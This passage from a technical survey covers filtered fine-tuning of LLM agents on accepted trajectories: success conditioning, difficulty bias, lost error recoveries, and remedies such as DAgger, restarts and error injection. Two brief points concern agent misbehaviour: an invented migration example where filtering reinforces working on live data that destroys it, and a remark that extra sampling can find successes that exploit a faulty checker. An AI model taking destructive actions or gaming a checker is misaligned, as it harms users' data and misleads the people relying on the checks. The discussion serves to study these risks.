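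The same reasoning applies to every choice within a run. Write $h$ for the history before one of the agent's messages, $V(h)$ for the chance that a run which has reached $h$ will end up accepted, and $V(h,a)$ for that chance once the agent has also taken action $a$. By Bayes' rule,

$$q(a \mid h) = \frac{P(a \mid h)\,P(\text{accepted} \mid h, a)}{P(\text{accepted} \mid h)} = p(a \mid h)\,\frac{V(h,a)}{V(h)}.$$

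Filtering thus reweights each action in proportion to its chance of later acceptance, and SFT trains the student to imitate the reweighted behaviour. Filtering also reweights histories in proportion to $V(h)$, so situations from which the teacher rarely succeeds become rarer in the kept data.

Suppose the agent with the date bug doesn't know where the source file is. Across many similar projects, it guesses a path half the time and lists the directory half the time. A guess is right 40% of the time, listing always works, and the agent eventually fixes the bug whichever it does. A filter that checks only the final tests has $V(h,a)=1$ for both actions, so guesses remain half of the kept choices. A zero-error rule has $V=0.4$ for guessing and $V=1$ for listing, so guesses fall to $0.4/1.4 = 29\%$ of the kept choices.

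This is how a student can do better than its teacher. If the student chooses according to $q$ at this step, its average chance of acceptance is

$$\sum_a q(a \mid h)\,V(h,a) = \frac{\sum_a p(a \mid h)\,V(h,a)^2}{V(h)} = V(h) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a \sim p}[V(h,a)]}{V(h)}.$$

Variance is never negative, so the chance can't fall. In the example, it rises from 70% to 83%. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that the improvement also holds for whole runs when the student makes every choice this way.

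The gain from filtering depends on how much the teacher's own choices affect acceptance. Russo gives an example in which the teacher chooses equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, although always picking the better action would give 50.5%. A rare good action gains more but can remain rare, and an action the teacher never takes stays at zero. For example, if the teacher takes an action 1% of the time and it always succeeds, while the alternatives succeed 10% of the time, its share rises to 9%.

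Russo also shows that the relative improvement at each step equals the $\chi^2$ divergence, which measures how far $q$ has moved from $p$. A developer can estimate the divergence from the two models' probabilities on the kept trajectories, without running the student, though Russo leaves open how well it works as a diagnostic in large-scale training.

The guarantee covers only exact imitation and one fixed definition of success. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) found that relabeling each run with whatever outcome it reached and then imitating it doesn't necessarily improve the agent. The guarantee also applies only to the acceptance rate, which may not be what the developer cares about.

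### Acceptance ignores how bad the failures were

In another invented example, an agent has to migrate a database. Working directly on the live data succeeds 60% of the time and destroys the data otherwise. Working on a copy succeeds only 50% of the time, but failure does no harm. Almost anyone would prefer to use the copy.

If the teacher picks each method half the time, the live method makes up $0.6/(0.6+0.5) = 54.5\%$ of the kept trajectories. A student that imitates them succeeds slightly more often than the teacher (55.5% against 55%) and destroys data more often (21.8% of runs against 20%). If the developer repeats the cycle with each student as the next teacher, the odds of the live method grow by a factor of 1.2 per round. After ten rounds, the agent uses it 86% of the time and destroys data in 34% of runs.

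Adding a check for destroyed data would change nothing here, because every run that destroys data already fails. The kept runs are all successful migrations and show no sign of the danger. The evidence is in the rejected runs, so a developer has to use those as well, for example by giving destructive failures a large negative reward in RL or by removing successful runs that used the risky method.

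Russo treats this as conditioning on a proxy. The gain on the true goal depends on how sharply the proxy separates actions and on how well its ranking of them correlates with their true value. With only the two migration methods, which the proxy and the true goal rank in opposite orders, the correlation is −1 and the update makes the worse method more likely.

A stricter threshold can have the same effect. Russo simulates 100 options. One reliably gives a reward of about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often give rewards near 0 or 1. Keeping only outcomes above a moderately high threshold favours the reliable option and works better than selecting in proportion to reward. With a very high threshold, most of the kept outcomes come from the volatile options, and average performance falls below the starting point.

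### Lucky environments

A run can also pass because of luck in the environment. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a gambling task that has three actions. The safe action always returns 1. The gamble returns 1 half the time but loses enough the other half to average −2.5. The third action never returns exactly 1. If the data contain all three equally often and a developer keeps only the runs that returned 1, a third of the kept runs are gambles. A model that imitates the kept runs earns $\tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5) + \tfrac{2}{3}(1) = -0.17$ on average, while always taking the safe action would earn 1. Collecting more data the same way won't fix this, because the filter removes every losing gamble.

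Paster and colleagues prove a general condition. They study models that act on a requested outcome, and a filter is the special case in which the request is always "accepted". A student that imitates the accepted runs exactly will pass every time if and only if acceptance carries no information about the environment's replies, given the full history. In the notation used above, the replies in the kept data follow

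$$q(o \mid h,a) = p(o \mid h,a)\,\frac{V(h,a,o)}{V(h,a)},$$

where $V(h,a,o)$ is the chance of acceptance after reply $o$. The argument against imitation therefore applies to a binary filter when two things hold at some step of the accepted runs: the history doesn't determine the reply, and some possible replies leave a better chance of acceptance than others. It doesn't apply if the tools are deterministic and the history fixes what they will return, or if the reply varies but makes no difference to acceptance.

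The date bug shows how this depends on the rule. The shell is deterministic, but the agent hasn't seen the directory, so it can't be sure what reply a guessed path will get. The outcome test keeps runs with wrong guesses because the agent recovers and passes anyway. The zero-error rule discards those runs, so guesses succeed 100% of the time in the kept data but 40% of the time in reality. The student still guesses in 29% of runs, so in 17% of runs it gets an error that no kept trajectory contains.

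This is consistent with Russo's result, since the student makes errors in fewer runs than the teacher (17% against 30%), though it is still not reliable. According to Russo, filtering selects both good actions and lucky draws, and the student can copy only the actions.

Luck also matters more in long runs. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) bounds the shortfall from the requested return with a term $\epsilon H^2$, among others, where $\epsilon$ is the chance that a step departs from its usual result and $H$ is the number of steps. That term allows for a reward at every step. With a single pass or fail at the end, the same argument gives $\epsilon H$, so a 0.1% chance per step adds up to 1 percentage point to the shortfall in a 10-step run and up to 4 in a 40-step run.

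Paster and colleagues address the problem by grouping runs so that a run's group doesn't depend on luck, then training on each group's average result. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, their agent won about 80% of games, compared with about 60% for one trained on individual outcomes. An agent developer could similarly repeat the same plan several times and accept it based on its average success. However, the theory requires the student to see the full history, which it can't do if the harness shortens or summarises the context.

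### Filtered fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

The comparison that Zelikman and colleagues drew between filtered training and RL has an exact form. Let $p_\theta$ be the distribution of the student's trajectories and $Z_\theta(x)$ its acceptance rate. RL with a reward for acceptance tries to maximise this rate, which is also the teacher's rate times the average of $p_\theta/p$ over the kept trajectories. Since $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for any positive $u$,

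$$Z_\theta(x) = Z(x)\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(\tau \mid x)}{p(\tau \mid x)}\right] \;\ge\; Z(x)\,\Big(1 + \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim q}\big[\log p_\theta(\tau \mid x) - \log p(\tau \mid x)\big]\Big).$$

Training can change only the average of $\log p_\theta$ on the right-hand side. The environment's replies have the same probability under student and teacher, so they cancel out, leaving the log-probabilities of the agent's tokens. Maximising the bound is therefore the same as SFT on the accepted trajectories, provided no trajectory is down-weighted.

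Qin and Springenberg (2025) use this view in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* to explain why SFT on filtered data often works well. The bound is tight when the student's and teacher's distributions match on the accepted trajectories, and it loosens as they diverge. Qin and Springenberg tighten it with importance weights on the training examples, and the modified method reached 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

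Russo shows that if the student starts as a copy of the teacher, its first training step has the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. Later steps on the same data pull the student towards the fixed target $q$, whereas in RL the target would change as the student generated new attempts. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues that training without negative examples keeps a model close to whatever generated its data, which limits progress until new data is sampled.

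The two methods can also produce very different models when the student can't represent $q$. Dymetman tests this in a toy case, using sequences of three symbols that pass if the first and last match. The original model passes 35% of the time, and the restricted student picks each symbol based only on the previous one. With filtered SFT, the student that best fits the data preserves variety but passes just 39% of the time, even though every training example passes. RL with a weak penalty for leaving the original model passes close to 100% of the time, but it produces a single one of the nine valid sequences 99.6% of the time.

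### Weighting tasks back

Weighting each kept trajectory by $1/Z(x)$ cancels the $Z(x)$ in the formula for $q(x)$ and restores the original shares of all tasks with at least some accepted attempts.

A cap on trajectories per task, such as ActICL's limit of two per question, is cruder and more common. Lambert compares selection with and without a per-prompt limit, using five prompts with four scored answers each. Choosing the best answer to each prompt covers all five prompts, while choosing the five best answers overall takes two from one prompt and none from another.

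If a developer makes $N$ attempts per task and keeps at most one success, a task with acceptance rate $Z(x)$ enters the data with probability $1-(1-Z(x))^N$. With eight attempts, that is almost 100% for a task with a 90% acceptance rate, 57% for one with a 10% rate and 8% for one with a 1% rate. If every success were kept, the easiest task would contribute nine times as many trajectories as the middle one on average. Keeping at most one reduces that ratio to less than two, but the hardest task is still usually absent.

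Equal weight per task also changes what training optimises. When a model trains on its own attempts, pooling all the successes pushes up its average success rate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that averaging the successes within each question first pushes up approximately the average *logarithm* of the success rate, because

$$\nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta(x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta Z_\theta(x)}{Z_\theta(x)} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau \mid x) \,\big|\, \text{accepted}\big].$$

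When training maximizes the logarithm of the success rate, a rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the logarithm and note that a flexible enough model has the same optimum with or without it. Real models share limited capacity between tasks, so the choice can matter. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the version that divides by the number of successes matched or beat standard RL methods in every setting tested.

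The correction is noisy because it depends on $Z(x)$, which developers have to estimate from a few attempts. *ANCORA* (2026) notes that one success in eight attempts gets eight times the weight it would have in a plain average. A single odd trajectory can therefore dominate what the student learns about a task. *DART-ES* (2026), which trains models by trying random changes to their parameters, uses a weight that rises as the past pass rate falls, up to a fixed ceiling. A ceiling reduces the noise but leaves some of the bias.

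Accepted runs are also more likely to be wrong on tasks that the teacher rarely solves. Suppose a test wrongly passes 1% of failed runs. If the teacher solves a task 90% of the time, about one accepted run in 900 is wrong, but if it solves the task 1% of the time, about half are. Weighting by $1/Z(x)$ multiplies the influence of accepted runs on these harder tasks, including the wrong ones.

More attempts can help with tasks that have no accepted trajectories, which weighting can't fix, because their true acceptance rate may be above zero. Eight failures in a row are consistent, at the 95% level, with a success rate of up to 31%. *DART-Math* (2024) found that models could eventually produce a correct answer to more than 99% of the questions in a standard mathematics test set. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes 2 attempts per problem at first, then 10 and then 100 on the harder ones.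 Sampling until every task has the same number of successes would remove the bias for all solvable tasks, but a task with a 1% acceptance rate would need 100 attempts per success on average. At SimSAT's cost of about $0.54 to generate and judge a trajectory, each accepted trajectory for that task would cost about $54.

Task weights also don't correct the selection within each task. In the length example, weighting the accepted 40-turn attempts by $1/0.129$ and the accepted 10-turn attempts by $1/0.599$ restores the 50:50 split. But under a zero-error rule, none of the accepted 40-turn attempts contains an error, although 87% of the 40-turn attempts did before filtering.

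## Hard and long tasks become rare

Difficulty bias is a selection bias in which the kept data contain a larger share of tasks that are easy for the teacher than the original pool did. A success filter causes it directly, and an error limit makes it worse if the hard tasks are also the long ones.

Suppose half the tasks in a pool take 10 turns and the teacher solves 80% of them, while the other half take 40 turns and the teacher solves 20%. Keeping only successes cuts the long tasks from 50% to 20% of the data. Adding a zero-error rule, at the 5% error rate per turn from the earlier length calculation, cuts them to 5%. If errors cause many of the failures, the two filters overlap and the second cut is smaller.

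Hard tasks do seem to be longer. In *OpenWebRL* (2026), a large Qwen model averaged 8.0 steps on the website tasks in WebVoyager. It averaged 11.5 steps on Online-Mind2Web and 14.2 on DeepShop, two other sets of website tasks where it succeeded less often. These averages include failed runs, which may contain unnecessary steps, so they probably overstate how long the harder tasks are.

The same pattern appears in AgentInstruct, the dataset that Zeng and colleagues built for AgentTuning. Its kept trajectories are much shorter than the average they list for test tasks of the same kind:

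| Kind of task | Share of instructions with a kept trajectory | Turns per kept trajectory | Average turns listed for test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 35.2% | 13.5 | 35 |
| Operating system | 30.1% | 3.9 | 8 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 23.6% | 3.7 | 5 |
| Knowledge graph | 13.0% | 6.0 | 15 |

The kept trajectories are shorter in all four rows. Filtering may not explain the whole difference, since the test averages could also include failed runs.

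### Testing for the bias on WebShop

Song, Xiong and colleagues (2024) looked for difficulty bias more directly in *AgentBank*. They pointed out that AgentInstruct had discarded more than 90% of its trajectories. Without the website-navigation tasks of Mind2Web, the figure is about 85%. Their test used WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent has to find and buy a product that matches an instruction. AgentInstruct had discarded 76% of its WebShop trajectories.

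A Llama-2-7B model was trained on 300 WebShop instances from AgentInstruct that had passed the filter, and 50 others that had passed it were held out. The model's average reward was 72.5 out of 100 on the training instances and 62.4 on WebShop's original test set, which had not been filtered.

That 10.1-point gap doesn't show that the filter kept easier tasks, because models usually do better on tasks they have trained on. When Song and colleagues repeated the test with their own dataset, AgentBank, the model had a similar gap, scoring 73.3 on the training tasks and 62.8 on the original test set. But it scored 62.3 on its held-out tasks, almost the same as on the original test set, so its gap came from having seen the training tasks, not from a difference in difficulty.

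The held-out tasks are the right comparison because they are as new to the model as the test tasks, so any difference in scores must come from the tasks or from chance. With AgentInstruct, both the trained model and a Llama model not trained on these trajectories did worse on the original test set than on the held-out tasks. That Llama model scored 17.8 on AgentInstruct's training tasks and 15.8 on the test set, whereas its three scores in the AgentBank test were all between 16.0 and 16.5.

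This is decent evidence that the tasks left after filtering were easier, but the test was small. If rewards on single tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over 50 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points. There is little sign that the bias did much harm here, since the two trained models scored 62.4 and 62.8 on the original test set.

AgentBank also filters its trajectories, although Song and colleagues mark it as having no difficulty bias. Its WebShop data combine 1,571 human trajectories with GPT runs whose reward exceeded 0.3, a looser filter than AgentInstruct's requirement of a perfect score. But its search-based question-answering data exclude every failed run.

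Filtering still excludes most WebShop tasks with newer models. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a filter that keeps only trajectories with full scores on 1,920 WebShop tasks. Qwen3.5-4B produced 497 accepted trajectories and Qwen3.5-9B produced 567, so at least 74% and 70% of the tasks, respectively, have no trajectory in the training data. The larger model's accepted trajectories were also longer, averaging 11.0 turns compared with 9.6. It may have completed some longer tasks, or it may just take more steps.

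### Skills that only hard tasks need

Losing hard tasks matters most when they need actions that easy tasks don't. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) gives an example from WebShop, where GPT-4, the teacher, solved about 35% of the training tasks. The usual next step is to train a student on those successes, let it attempt all the tasks, add its own successes to the data, and repeat. After several rounds, about half of the tasks GPT-4 had failed, or roughly a third of the whole set, were still unsolved.

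The students also rarely learned to use two navigation actions, "Next", which opens the next page of search results, and "Back", which returns to the search. An agent needs these when the right product isn't on the first page or the first search was poor. GPT-4 tried both, using "Next" in 16.8% of tasks, but its runs with these actions seldom succeeded, so few reached the training data.

This can happen even when the action is not a mistake. Suppose 20% of tasks require clicking "Next", and the teacher solves 10% of those and 50% of the others. Tasks that require "Next" then make up $0.02/(0.02+0.40)$, or about 5%, of the kept data. Almost all of the student's training examples are searches where the first page was enough, so it may choose a poor match from that page instead of clicking "Next".

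*Exploring Expert Failures* uses the failed GPT-4 runs to get successful trajectories for these tasks. The student takes over from several intermediate states of a failed run and tries to finish the task. If it succeeds, GPT-4's actions before the takeover become the first part of a successful trajectory. The method adds the helpful actions to the training data and leaves out those that look harmful. Comparing restarts can help tell them apart. If the student succeeds from turn 4 but not from turn 6, GPT-4 probably went wrong in between.

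Restarting works because it skips the step that the student almost never takes. If the student clicks "Next" 2% of the time and then finishes the task 30% of the time, eight attempts have a 5% chance of producing at least one success when they start from the beginning, and a 94% chance when they start from the second page.

The trained agent solved 62% of WebShop tasks, compared with 53.6% for repeated success filtering, but the 62% version also used failed runs from GPT-3.5 and more simulated attempts. With GPT-4's runs alone, the method reached 58.4%, so 4.8 points is a fairer estimate of the gain. The agent also used "Next" and "Back" in a larger share of its successes than the baselines did. The method can't help with a task if the teacher never made useful progress on it, and it needs an environment that can return to an earlier state.

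### Getting the original task solved

*WEFT* also restores earlier states, but it lets the teacher itself retry only the subtask it failed. This matters most for long tasks, and WEFT's tasks have a median of 20 subtasks. If the teacher passes each subtask 90% of the time, a complete run of 20 subtasks succeeds 12% of the time. Three more complete attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 40%, while up to three retries for each subtask raise it to 99.8%. A task with 5 subtasks would reach 97% with complete retries, so retrying whole runs leaves a strong bias towards short tasks, and retrying subtasks almost removes it.

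The WEFT experiments compared the two kinds of retry using the same pool of tasks and the same number of accepted trajectories. With three retries allowed, the model trained on subtask retries scored 1.85 points higher on Toolathlon-Verified and 2.17 points higher on AutomationBench, two tests of long tool-use tasks, and about the same on a third test, Claw-Eval. The gains are modest, but they don't come from having more trajectories.

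Retrying subtasks requires a reliable check for each one, and a subtask that the teacher can't do still removes the entire task. The teacher also can't change its solution to a subtask once that solution has passed its check, even if it makes a later subtask harder.

When developers cannot restore a state or check a subtask, they can sample hard tasks more often. *DART-Math* shows how underrepresented hard tasks can become when developers sample all tasks equally. It examines the MATH portion of MetaMathQA, a synthetic dataset with solutions from GPT-3.5. MATH is a collection of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, and the hardest level was the largest in the original training set. After rejection sampling, 51.1% of the problems at that level had no correct new solution, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the solutions.

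DART-Math tries two corrections. The first samples until every problem has 40 correct solutions. The second deliberately favours hard problems by making the number of correct solutions proportional to the share of attempts that fail, up to 192 for the hardest. Both cap the attempts per problem, so the very hardest problems can still end up with fewer correct solutions than the target. The second method also guarantees at least one new solution for each easy problem, because models trained without them did worse on easy problems.

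Each method produced about 590,000 examples, and models trained on them did better than models trained on the same number from ordinary rejection sampling. This is good evidence that the mix of difficulty matters in mathematics. The result carries over less easily to agents, because DART-Math could generate about 35,000 solutions an hour on one A100 GPU, while a single agent trajectory can take hours. DART-Math also checks only the final answer, so some of the extra solutions to hard problems are probably lucky guesses.

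A cheaper option is to show the teacher the answer, which Song and colleagues call answer forcing. They used it for database queries and some programming tasks. They gave GPT-4 its failed trajectory and the correct answer, asked it to solve the task again, and ran the new actions in the real environment to check them. They repeated this for runs that still failed.

Answer forcing can recover tasks that no reasonable number of ordinary attempts would solve, but it gives the teacher information that the student won't have. For example, if four tables in a database could plausibly hold a price, a teacher that has seen the answer can open the right one first every time and write a convincing reason for it. The student learns to pick a table confidently, but without the answer it may be right only a quarter of the time, and it sees few examples of checking the other tables.

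Human annotators compared 100 answer-forced database trajectories with ordinary ones. They preferred the answer-forced trajectory in 11 cases and the ordinary one in 16, and called the other 73 ties. The two kinds look about equally good, but this comparison doesn't test whether an agent could have chosen the same steps without knowing the answer. The same concern applies to two household datasets in AgentBank, where a search program with access to the simulation's full state found the best sequence of actions. These trajectories average about 30 turns, so they add some needed length, but the agent in them may walk straight to an object it has never seen.

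### Changing the goal to fit the run

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, leaves the failed run as it is and changes the instruction. If an agent compares seven suppliers and picks one just above the price limit, it has failed its task, but its run is a good example of comparing suppliers. The method has four stages:

1. A program or a language model classifies the failure and discards runs with serious flaws, such as invented observations.
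2. It lists what the agent did achieve.
3. A model writes a new instruction that the run satisfies, and a different model checks the match.
4. The run joins the training data under its new instruction.

Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, and tested on 200 separate tasks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on the successes solved 17.8% of them. Adding the relabelled failures raised this to 24.0%. Also training the model to prefer a run paired with its new goal over the same run paired with the old one raised it to 26.5%.

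A control trained with random instructions scored 20.4%, also above the model trained on successes alone. So up to 2.6 of the 8.7 points may come from training on more website interactions, whether or not the instructions match them, but most of the improvement depends on accurate relabelling. Human annotators judged 5.9% of the new labels invalid when one model checked them and 2.9% when two did.

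Relabelling helped most with runs that were incomplete (11.0 points) or broke a constraint (9.6 points). It helped least with tool errors (2.0 points), because a crashed run has usually achieved little. Relabelling also changed the mix of goals. Ding grouped the instructions into 18 types and found that the relabelled runs covered 14 and the successful runs 11. Three types, including price-range comparisons, appeared only after relabelling.

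But the original hard task is still missing, because the data now contain a run that compares suppliers but none that finds one below the limit. Ding tells the model to write a new goal as complex as the old one, but the new goal is probably easier for that agent, since the agent reached it. The earlier warning from Eysenbach and colleagues about imitating relabelled runs also applies. Relabelling is therefore better at saving useful behaviour from failed runs than at correcting difficulty bias.

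### When dropping a task is right

Some unsolved tasks should be dropped because they have impossible instructions, faulty tools or a checker that rejects correct work, and applying some of the remedies to them would do harm. Extra sampling uses most of its attempts on tasks that can't succeed, and any success it finds may exploit a fault in the checker. Answer forcing would teach an agent to give answers that the instruction doesn't support.

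Such faults can be common. The WEFT developers generated 5,000 candidate tasks for RL and had a model attempt each one 16 times. They scored every attempt with both the task's own checker and a language model using written criteria, and kept only the 1,954 tasks where the two sets of scores agreed well enough. Some of the other 61% may have been sound, because the test relies on correlation, which is undefined if all 16 attempts get the same score. A sound task on which every attempt scored zero could therefore fail the test, which would bring back some difficulty bias.

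A task that one person fails may still be solvable. In *WebShop* (2022), the paper that introduced the environment, paid workers succeeded on 50.0% of tasks. The best worker succeeded on 69.5% and the worst on only 10%, and some of the failures came from impatience.

A developer has better ways to tell hard tasks from broken ones. The easiest is to run a known solution through the checker. For example, Marathoner's tasks come from real code changes, so the original change should pass its own tests. If it doesn't, either the environment or the tests are broken.

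If a task has no known solution, the developer can check whether it is solvable by making more attempts and trying other models and harnesses. One genuine success proves that it is. By this standard, nearly all of DART-Math's test problems were solvable, assuming the correct answers weren't guesses. Failures only put an upper limit on the success rate, which is probably below 3% after 100 independent failures.

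Failed runs can also help identify why a task fails. If different models all stop at the same tool error, the tool is the likely cause, but if they fail in many different places, the task may just be hard. WEFT uses a language model to sort failures this way, then repairs the faulty tool, task or checker instead of dropping the task. After three rounds of repairs, with the same set of tasks and the same number of attempts, scores on the three benchmarks rose by 3.65 to 5.25 points.

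## Errors and recoveries disappear

A zero-error rule keeps only runs in which every call worked, so even when hard tasks are restored to the training data, the mistakes that agents make on them are still missing. SFT then trains the student to continue error-free histories and never shows it what to write after an error message.

The student will still make errors, because it imitates the data imperfectly, but none of its training histories contain any. If it makes an error in 5% of its turns, then on average 56% of the turns in a 40-turn run will have at least one error already in the history, compared with 20% in a 10-turn run.

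In the date-bug example, if the student guesses a wrong path, the filtered data contains no example of listing the directory next. The student may still recover, since it probably saw many error messages before this training. But it may also guess another path or continue as if it had read the file, and each such turn takes it further from the training data.

A filter that checks only the final result keeps trajectories in which the teacher recovers from an error, but it still makes errors rarer because it removes trajectories in which they lead to failure.

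### How small errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard account of this problem. They consider a learner that copies an expert over $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the situations that the expert visits, the learner picks a different action with probability $\epsilon$. The total costs $J$ of the learner $\pi$ and the expert $\pi^*$ then satisfy

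$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The bound grows with the square of $T$ because a longer run has more chances for a first mistake and more later steps for that mistake to affect. For example, an agent that has a 1% chance of a mistake on each turn and never recovers takes 0.53 wrong turns on average in a 10-turn run and 7.2 in a 40-turn run. If it always recovered on the next turn, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.4. If only task success matters, the loss can't exceed the chance of making any mistake, but that chance is 33% for the 40-turn run.

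Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it reaches, including those after its own mistakes.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything and repeat.

With enough rounds, the learner's extra cost is at most about $uT\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows only in proportion to $T$. If a mistake ruins the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows with $T^2$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no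 algorithm avoids this squared growth in the worst case, even one that can query the expert at will. Examples of recovery can therefore help an agent that guessed a wrong path, but not one that has deleted the only copy of a file.

DAgger seems to help language-model agents. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small Qwen models to fix software bugs. At each turn, either the student or a 30-billion-parameter teacher acted, chosen at random, and the teacher's share of turns fell as training went on. Whoever acted, the student trained on the message the teacher would have sent. The 4-billion-parameter student solved 27.3% of SWE-Bench Verified and the 8-billion one 29.8%. Both beat students trained by SFT on successful teacher runs. They also beat the best alternative, in which the student acts alone and learns from the teacher's token probabilities,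 by 3.9 and 3.6 points.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) points out that a student can also reach situations its training data doesn't cover without making a mistake, just by approaching a problem differently from the expert. In its method, the student starts a run and the expert finishes it.

### Filters and strong teachers

Filtering reweights each history $h$ in proportion to $V(h)$, the probability that a run continuing from $h$ is accepted. If the filter rejects every run that contains an error, $V(h)$ is zero for every history with an error. But if the teacher is strong, histories with the kinds of mistakes a weak student makes may be rare even before filtering.

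Loosening the filter helps only with recoveries that the teacher produced. In *TermiGen* (Zhu, Nie and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 inspected 50 ordinary command-line runs that it had generated as the teacher. About half the errors were failures to check the result before finishing, and another 19% were misreadings of files or system state. The teacher rarely assumed that a missing tool existed or ignored a stated requirement. If a student model often makes either mistake, even unfiltered data would give it few examples of how to recover.

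### Training on recoveries or on successes

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of what recoveries add, using computer-use agents, which operate desktop programs with a mouse, a keyboard and sometimes a command line. They joined existing tasks into long workflows in which later steps depend on earlier results, and had six agents attempt them. For each failure, they located the root cause, the earliest wrong action that the agent never undid. They then restored the computer to its state at that point, or up to 25 steps later, so that another run could continue from there.

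To make training data, they had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continue from these states with a hint about what had gone wrong. If eight attempts failed, they gave a more detailed hint, then a third hint, and finally let a teacher model try once. They kept the first continuation that completed the task and deleted the hint. The student therefore trains on ordinary-looking histories that contain a mistake and learns to produce the repair. This gave 8,577 trajectories averaging 60 steps.

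The comparison model trained on successful runs from the same workflows, with the same number of tokens. Hu and colleagues tested both models on failures by the original Qwen model, without telling them that anything was wrong. They report three measures:

- The Error-Awareness Rate is the share of runs in which the agent, soon after taking over, says that something went wrong earlier. A language model judges this from the agent's reasoning.
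- The Rubric Score is the weighted share of the task's requirements that the agent meets.
- Pass@3 is the share of tasks that the agent completes fully in at least one of three runs.

They also measured Pass@3 from a clean start on MyPCBench, the source of the original tasks, and on Odysseys, a set of tasks on live websites.

| Training data | Error-Awareness Rate | Rubric Score after takeover | Pass@3 after takeover | Clean-start Pass@3, MyPCBench | Clean-start Pass@3, Odysseys |
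|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

The clean-start results are the most persuasive. On MyPCBench, the recovery-trained model solved about 45 of 184 tasks and the other model about 25, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. An agent can go wrong at many points in a long task, so a model that repairs its mistakes can finish more long tasks.

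The gain in awareness is harder to interpret because every test state contained a mistake, so an agent that doubted all earlier work would score 100%. The model also did better from clean starts, which makes it unlikely that it just learned to doubt everything, since that would waste steps.

Many agents also identified a problem but left the damaged file or record as it was. Across the six original agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent noticed the mistake, compared with 12.2% when it didn't. Even after recovery training, the model completed only 1.9% of the tasks it took over, and none when it took over 20 or more steps after the mistake.

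Although the two training sets have the same number of tokens, the successful runs may come disproportionately from easier workflows, while the hints helped the model finish tasks on which an agent had already failed. Part of the gain could therefore come from training on harder tasks. The recovery data also include work by stronger agents, such as GPT 5.5, in the history that the student reads.

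### Injecting errors during generation

TermiGen makes the teacher produce the missing errors. At each step, with probability 0.2, the system tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make a plausible mistake. The mistakes come from five groups:

- misreading the state of the system
- getting a command wrong
- assuming that a missing tool or service exists
- neglecting a requirement
- finishing without checking the result

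A critic model checks that each mistake is believable and will produce informative feedback, and the system then actually runs the command. On the next step without an injected mistake, the teacher has to diagnose what went wrong and fix it. The system decides independently at each step whether to inject a mistake, so several can occur in a row.

The trajectories average 25.5 turns, so a typical one contains about five deliberate mistakes. Fewer than one in 200 trajectories of that length would contain none, so a filter that rejects any trajectory with an error would discard nearly the whole dataset.

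Zhu and colleagues trained one student on 800 of these trajectories and another on 800 that the teacher had generated normally. The student trained on injected errors solved 25.0% of the tasks in TerminalBench 1.0, and the other solved 21.8%. The normal trajectories contained some accidental errors, so the experiment compared many varied errors with a few typical ones. The 3.2-point difference is modest, given that they report an uncertainty of 1.8 points for their main model.

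They also varied how many of a task's tests a trajectory had to pass to enter the training set:

| Required share of tests passed | Trajectories | TerminalBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,040 | 25.0% |
| At least 50% | 2,696 | 26.3% |
| No requirement | 3,291 | 31.3% |

The looser rules also produced more data, which could explain some of the improvement. But the model trained on 800 trajectories scored 25.0%, the same as the one trained on 2,040 fully successful ones, so if the two sets were otherwise similar, the amount of data alone isn't the main reason. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the strict rule removes hard tasks, and that a run that fails overall can still contain several good repairs.

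### Continuing a student's failed run

*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the student model's own failures. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, attempts a command-line task in a virtual machine, and the system saves the machine's state when the attempt ends. If the attempt failed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads the history and continues from the saved state. It is told that the attempt failed but not which tests failed, so it has to find the problem itself.

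Four filters then remove continuations that fail the task's tests, contain malformed calls, break the task's rules, or keep repeating a failed action without changing anything. This leaves about 10,000 recoveries. The student's own failed attempt is included as context, but the student trains only on the teacher's tokens. An acceptance rule can therefore apply strict checks to the teacher's tokens while leaving errors in the context.

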